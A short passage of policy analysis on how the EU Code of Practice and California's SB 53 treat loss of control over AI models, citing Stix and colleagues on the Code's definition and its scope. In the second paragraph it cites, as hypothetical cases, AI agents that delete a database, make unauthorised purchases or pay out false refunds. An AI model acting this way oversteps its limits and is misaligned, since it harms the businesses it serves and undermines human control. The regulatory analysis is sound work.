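The EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 both treat loss of control mainly as a matter for the developers of advanced models. According to Stix and colleagues, the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which developers must assess and mitigate. It defines the risk as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". SB 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report.

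The Code's definition, read literally, could cover an agent that deletes a database or buys something without permission. Stix and colleagues doubt that its drafters meant this, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. On their narrower reading, the definition would not cover a support agent that pays thousands of dollars in false refunds. They mention no duty under either text for a shop to test its own agent, so a shop that wants such a test would have to run it or negotiate for it with its supplier.
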